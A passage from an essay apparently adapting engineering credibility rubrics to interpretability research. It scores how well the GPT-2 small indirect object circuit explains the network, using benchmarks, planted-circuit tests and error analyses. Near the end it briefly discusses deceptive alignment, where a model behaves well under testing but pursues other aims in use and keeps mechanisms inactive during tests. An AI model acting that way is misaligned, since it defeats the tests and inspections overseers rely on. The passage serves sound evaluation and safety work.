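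| **Tool verification:** does the method find circuits that somebody already knows? | No test | Finds known circuits in simple networks | Finds them in trained networks, and finds nothing comparable in random ones | The same with the settings used for the claim, on networks that resemble the target |
| **Estimation error:** how much would a rerun change? | One run | Error bars on one circuit's score | Search repeated with other samples and seeds; approximations checked against exact interventions | The same for every part of the explanation, with enough inputs to bound rare cases |
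| **Validation:** does the explanation predict new behaviour? | Only the examples used to find it | Interventions on fresh examples of the same kind | Advance predictions for some new kinds of input; a search for failures | Blind predictions over the whole input range, including inputs designed by an opponent |
| **Uncertainty:** which other explanations remain? | One explanation and no error bars | Sampling variation or rival explanations reported, but not kept apart | Sampling variation reported separately from the differences between rivals | The same after a systematic search for rivals, with each one's prediction for the decision |
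| **Replication:** who else has checked? | Nobody outside the team | Outsiders rerun the team's code | Outsiders reproduce the main results with their own code or data | Outsiders with full access test every important claim and publish freely |

The first two rows correspond to Sandia's elements for geometry and physics, and the next four to code verification, solution verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Replication has its own row because Sandia mixed peer review into every other element, which caused confusion over who had reviewed what.

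### The errors a circuit leaves out

An average can hide the cases that matter most to the hospital. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the indirect object circuit with the full network, GPT-2 small, on each of 100,000 new sentences. The network preferred the wrong name in 884 of them. The circuit gave the same name as the network on 99.5% of the sentences the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those the network got wrong. On the rest of those 884, the circuit gave the right name. The same circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on the average measure that most researchers use.

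These figures put the circuit's overall agreement with the network at about 98.8%. Predicting that GPT-2 small always picks the right name requires no knowledge of attention heads, yet that prediction would match the network 99.1% of the time. The circuit contains far more information than this rule, but overall agreement doesn't reflect that because easy cases dominate the score.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts by adding 63 combinations of a head and a word position to the circuit. They tested the result on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the network had answered incorrectly. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, a gain of 137, but the circuit stopped agreeing with the network on 106 sentences that the network had answered correctly. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the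 choice of heads mattered.

The word for the object being given was part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from that word's position with information from the same sentence when the object was "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The three-step explanation doesn't mention the object.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern by searching for the circuit's worst cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, they measured how far the circuit's output probabilities differed from the network's on a million pairs of sentences, one to be completed and one to supply the replacement activity. They found that the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and suspected that parts of the network outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. Their data contained only eight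 objects, presumably not including morphine, so the hospital can't assume that the circuit covers its log.

The gap between right and wrong answers is smaller on other tasks, and part of it comes from questions on which the model was nearly undecided. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma-2 2B matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers on which the model was about as undecided as it was on its errors. On the indirect object task, the gap remained after the same adjustment for indecision. The coverage row therefore requires separate figures for right and wrong answers, though not every circuit will necessarily do badly on errors.

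Some explanations cover more of the network by first replacing parts of it. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers can train a substitute for the network's MLPs, the layers that process each word position separately, so that its activity splits into features people can label. They then draw an attribution graph of how these features influence one another on a single prompt. The substitute is only approximate, so the graph also includes "error nodes" for the difference between the substitute's output and the original's. These nodes stand for computation that nobody has explained, and a graph may look complete even when much of the influence on the answer passes through them.

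One way to measure the gap uses the loss, a number that rises as a model predicts text less well. The share recovered is

(loss with the substitute − loss with the part removed) / (original loss − loss with the part removed).

If the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.5 with the substitute and 8.0 with the part removed, the substitute recovers (3.5 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0), or 90%. But if a cruder way of removing the part raises the loss to 13.0, the same substitute recovers 95%. Barez and colleagues allow several ways of removing it, so an assessor should record which the team used. Neither figure shows whether the unexplained remainder slightly affects ordinary sentences or severely affects a few dangerous ones.

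### Derived or fitted

Sandia's physics row separates models that rest on physical principles from curves fitted to data. A similar row for circuits would separate cases where someone has worked out what each part does from cases where they have only adjusted the whole circuit until its output matched the full model's.

For the main name-copying heads, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended only to a name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the heads that suppress the repeated name, they separated the signal carrying the name itself from the signal carrying its position, and found that position mattered more.

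A fitted adjustment can score well on one measure and still explain little. Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the original circuit that pushed it towards the repeated name. They chose the constant so that the circuit matched the version with extra heads in its agreement on right answers. The adjusted circuit made errors, but it reproduced only 20.4% of the network's own, compared with 75.1% for the version with extra heads.

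Another test used a form of ablation in which a program learns the replacement values that bring the circuit's output closest to the network's. Agreement on right answers rose to nearly 100%, but agreement on errors fell to 10%. An analyst who checked only the right answers would have concluded that tuning improved the explanation. Level 3 in the mechanism row therefore rules out tuning to the network's outputs.

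### Circuits that somebody planted

Engineers verify a simulation code by running it on a problem whose answer they already know. To test their methods the same way, interpretability researchers need networks whose circuits they already know, and ordinary training doesn't produce them.

Tracr (2023) is a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used two Tracr networks to check three statistical tests of a circuit. The first test is whether the circuit and the full network outperform each other about equally often, as they should. The second is whether the rest of the network, with the circuit removed, performs in a way unrelated to the full network. The third is whether removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing one added at random.

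Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three, although it was more faithful than most random circuits, even when those contained 90% of the network's connections. The first test is oddly strict because it counts how often the circuit falls short but ignores by how much, so a circuit that was always slightly worse would fail. The other two failures are more informative, since they point to relevant computation outside the circuit and unnecessary connections inside it.

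Tracr networks are a poor stand-in for trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a more realistic set of 86 small transformers, including one for a simplified version of the indirect object task. They assigned each step of a known program to a part of a new network and trained the network so that swapping activity in that part had the same effect as swapping the corresponding value in the program. They also swapped activity in the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output. Without this penalty, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 could compute part of the answer outside the supposed circuit.

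Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of these networks and measured how reliably each ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, did best. A gradient-based method that averages over several intermediate inputs was statistically indistinguishable from it. A simpler gradient-based method did poorly.

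The way the team made the networks may explain part of that ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the parts matched the program perfectly. Small gradients would hurt gradient-based methods more than ACDC. The planted circuits may also be less certain than they look, because parts outside the circuit affected the output when the team set activity to zero instead of swapping or averaging it.

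Each network also does only one task. Gupta and colleagues call the set a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on it won't succeed on a large language model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a large model has backup parts and thousands of overlapping tasks. Level 3 therefore requires test networks that resemble the target.

### Controls that should find nothing

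A search for a circuit nearly always finds one. Even a network with random weights will assign a slightly higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" on some sentences, and some of its heads will contribute to that difference. If a method describes these heads as convincingly as it describes those of a trained network, the description is an artifact of the method. Lan and colleagues therefore include tests on random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights among the checks an auditor should expect. The method's results should be clearly worse in these tests.

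A simpler method can also serve as a control. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks, four language models and one network with a known circuit. One half tests whether a method can locate a concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. Researchers swap the supposed concept between two prompts and check whether the output changes as expected. Features found by sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, which require no extra training. A method that learned from labelled examples of the concept did best.

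This result is compatible with sparse autoencoders finding information, since the neurons may carry it too. But an analyst who reported only the autoencoder's score would have credited the method with information that was available without it.

The other half of MIB compares ways of finding circuits. It fixes the altered prompts used for patching, removing one choice that made earlier results hard to compare. It also keeps a private test set whose indirect object sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that depends on particular names should score lower there. The benchmark still scores average performance, and Zhang and colleagues used its public tasks to find circuits that missed many errors. A high place on its leaderboard would therefore not be enough for level 2 in the coverage row.

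### Reruns, rivals and rare cases

Estimation error is the error that remains when an analyst uses a sound method with limited data and computing time. Earlier studies found that circuits change with the sample of sentences and with the use of fast approximations. Analysts can reduce this instability. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants in a competition based on MIB did particularly well by combining several methods or by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. However, filtering can reduce coverage because it may remove a component that matters only occasionally.

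Measuring rare cases takes many more examples than measuring averages. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many sentences an analyst must sample to set a limit on the discrepancy between a circuit and its network. The analyst needs 1,049 sentences to be 95% sure that the limit holds for 99% of all sentences, and 31,236 to be 99.9% sure that it holds for 99.9%. Even with the larger sample, if the hospital makes 10,000 entries a year, about ten could exceed the limit.

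Such limits assume that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. They don't hold when an opponent searches for the one sentence in 10,000 that breaks the explanation. A nurse who wanted to hide a theft could try different wordings until the software wrote down someone else's name. Level 3 of validation therefore requires inputs from people who are trying to make the explanation fail.

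Such a worst-case search can also produce evidence in a circuit's favour. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested another circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes a range of years with a later year. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer still matched the network's. Their test was harsher than the one researchers had built these circuits for, because the replacement activity could come from a sentence with a different place and object. This may explain some of the indirect object circuit's large discrepancies, but the year circuit did much better under similarly free pairing.

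The uncertainty row separates doubts that more data would settle from rival explanations that more data would not rule out. An analyst who finds rival explanations must state where their predictions differ. Mahale proposed that evidence is fit for a regulatory file only if one claim dominates across analyses. Even the most lenient version of this rule required 80% of the analyses to reach the same claim. In the flip-rate study, the most common claim reached about half that share. Fixing the metric removed the most disagreement in that study and fixing the sample of sentences removed almost none, so a regulator who standardized only the sentences would gain little.

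Replication depends on access to the model. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, but outsiders need the developer's permission to see a commercial model's weights, and often to publish what they find. An assessor should record whether each permission is required.

### Scoring the indirect object circuit

The hospital sets its required levels before it sees any scores. It requires level 3 in validation, because nobody would check the names afterwards, and level 2 in the other rows. A student studying how small models handle grammar might need only level 1.

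The rubric also has a cap like Sandia's. Validation and uncertainty can each score at most one level above the lower of the scores for tool verification and estimation error. This is one level stricter than Sandia's cap, so the table shows scores before and after the cap is applied.

| Row | Score | Required | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 2 | Zhang and colleagues measured right and wrong answers separately, but Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and unexplained |
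| Mechanism | 2 | 2 | Wang and colleagues confirmed the main functions by interventions and weights, but not all of them |
| Tool verification | 0 | 2 | Wang and colleagues report no trial of their search on a network with a known circuit, such as those of Gupta and colleagues |
| Estimation error | 1 | 2 | Zhang and colleagues give error bars for the circuit's scores, but the circuit comes from a single search by hand |
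| Validation | 2, capped at 1 | 3 | Wang and colleagues predicted a new weakness, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for failures |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 2 | Zhang and colleagues report sampling variation for this circuit, but Mahale separated its effect from that of other choices only for circuits from automated searches |
| Replication | 2 | 2 | Zhang and colleagues reproduced the main results on their own sentences |

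The coverage score could have been 2 if the circuit had included the MLPs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small can still do the task when any one MLP after the first layer is removed, but not when all of them are. So the MLPs do something essential that the three steps don't describe. Even among the attention heads, a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the circuit and the network 3.09 units apart in their preference for the right name, compared with the network's average preference of 3.56.

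The mechanism score is no higher than 2 because Wang and colleagues list checks they did not have time to do. They had not shown from the weights that the heads for detecting a repeated name compare names. They also had not worked out how another group, the induction heads, produces the position signal.

Tool verification is the score most open to dispute. An assessor could argue for a 1 because ACDC automates much of what Wang and colleagues did by hand, and it performed well on InterpBench. But a test of ACDC doesn't cover their decisions about which heads to follow up, how to group them and when to stop. Tracr was not available when they did the work, so they can't be faulted for not using it, but the evidence is still missing.

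Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating the other name would cause errors, and the validation score rests partly on that prediction. A control sentence that used the already repeated name again led to errors in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence alone did not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They did not predict how large the effect would be, and none of the published tests used hospital sentences, so the claim could not reach level 3 even without the cap.

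The replication score is based partly on a test of the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues took the altered signal from the heads that suppress the repeated name and passed it to the name-copying heads of the original circuit. This reproduced the network's wrong answer in 120 of 137 cases, which supports the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to both groups of heads. The hypothesis tests and the worst-case study share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they are less independent of each other than they are of the original team.

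The minimum is 0, for tool verification. An assessor should report it with the row's name, because a 0 alone could mean anything from an untested tool to an explanation nobody has replicated. Five of the seven rows fall short of what the hospital required. If the assessor gave tool verification a 1, the cap would no longer lower the validation score and the minimum would rise to 1, but the same five rows would still fall short.

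The hospital should keep the nurse's check. The figure beside the coverage score supports this more directly than any of the levels. If the log's sentences resemble the templates, about 88 of 10,000 entries would have the wrong name, and the circuit would reproduce only about 13 of those errors, so it can't be used to flag the risky entries.

Adding the 63 combinations would help with that, because the enlarged circuit reproduces most errors. But nobody can summarise that circuit in three steps, and the developer's argument depended on the simple version. The hospital would have to test the software directly on old log entries in any case, so the circuit would be worth the extra work only if it predicted failures that these tests had missed.

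### Where the analogy fails

A fire simulation code solves equations for mass, momentum and energy that engineers trust even for fires they haven't tested. No such equations connect a circuit's labels to the network's behaviour. The network's arithmetic is known exactly, but an explanation simplifies it drastically, and no law determines which simplifications remain valid on a new sentence. For example, a head that copied names in every test may do something else when the sentence mentions a necklace. A level 3 for mechanism therefore gives less assurance than Sandia's level 3 for physics, which requires a sound basis for extrapolation.

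Solution verification also has no full counterpart, because no accepted theory predicts how a circuit's error should change as the circuit grows. Scores don't even have to rise toward the full network's score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, circuits of about 260 connections averaged 149% of that score, while one with 6,498 connections, found by another method, reached 99%.

Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. They then calculate two areas. The first, under the curve, is larger when the circuits contain parts that help with the task. The second, between the curve and 100%, is smaller when the circuits behave like the full network, including its faults. If one method's circuits score 80% at nearly every size and another's score 120%, the first area is 0.8 for one and 1.2 for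 the other, but the second area is 0.2 for both.

These areas are useful for comparing methods but are poor estimates of the error in one explanation. The circuits that a person might be able to understand are those with up to 1% of the connections, or about 325 in GPT-2 small. As the areas are defined, these circuits cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a method could do badly on all of them with little effect on its score.

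Sampling error is better understood, because ordinary statistics provides error bars and the limits that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived. We lack a theory of the error that comes from what the analyst left out.

Averages are also riskier here than in many engineering problems. A component in a slightly hotter fire usually gets slightly hotter, so tests at two temperatures help predict what happens at temperatures in between. But GPT-2 small can output different names for two sentences that differ in a single noun, and one noun doesn't lie between two others in any obvious sense, so good results on "bone" and "snack" are little help in predicting what happens with "morphine".

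The last difference is that a model, unlike a steel cone, may behave differently because it is being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that ordinary behavioural measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but pursues other aims in use. There is no reason to think GPT-2 small does this. For a more capable model, blind predictions, made before the analyst sees the measurements, would not be enough, because the model might still detect the test.

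Interpretability is supposed to help with this problem by examining the computation instead of the answers. But researchers find circuits by running the model on test inputs, so they would miss a mechanism that stays inactive during tests. An assessor could ask for inputs copied from real use, which would be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

Testing even a simple network can change how it behaves. In GPT-2 small, backup heads took over when other heads were knocked out. Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the indirect object circuit by swapping in activity from altered sentences did more harm than knocking out the entire network the same way. The effect vanished when they set the activity to zero instead, so they attribute it to how they made the altered sentences. A thermocouple can also disturb the temperature it measures, but engineers can use the theory of heat flow to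 correct for this.
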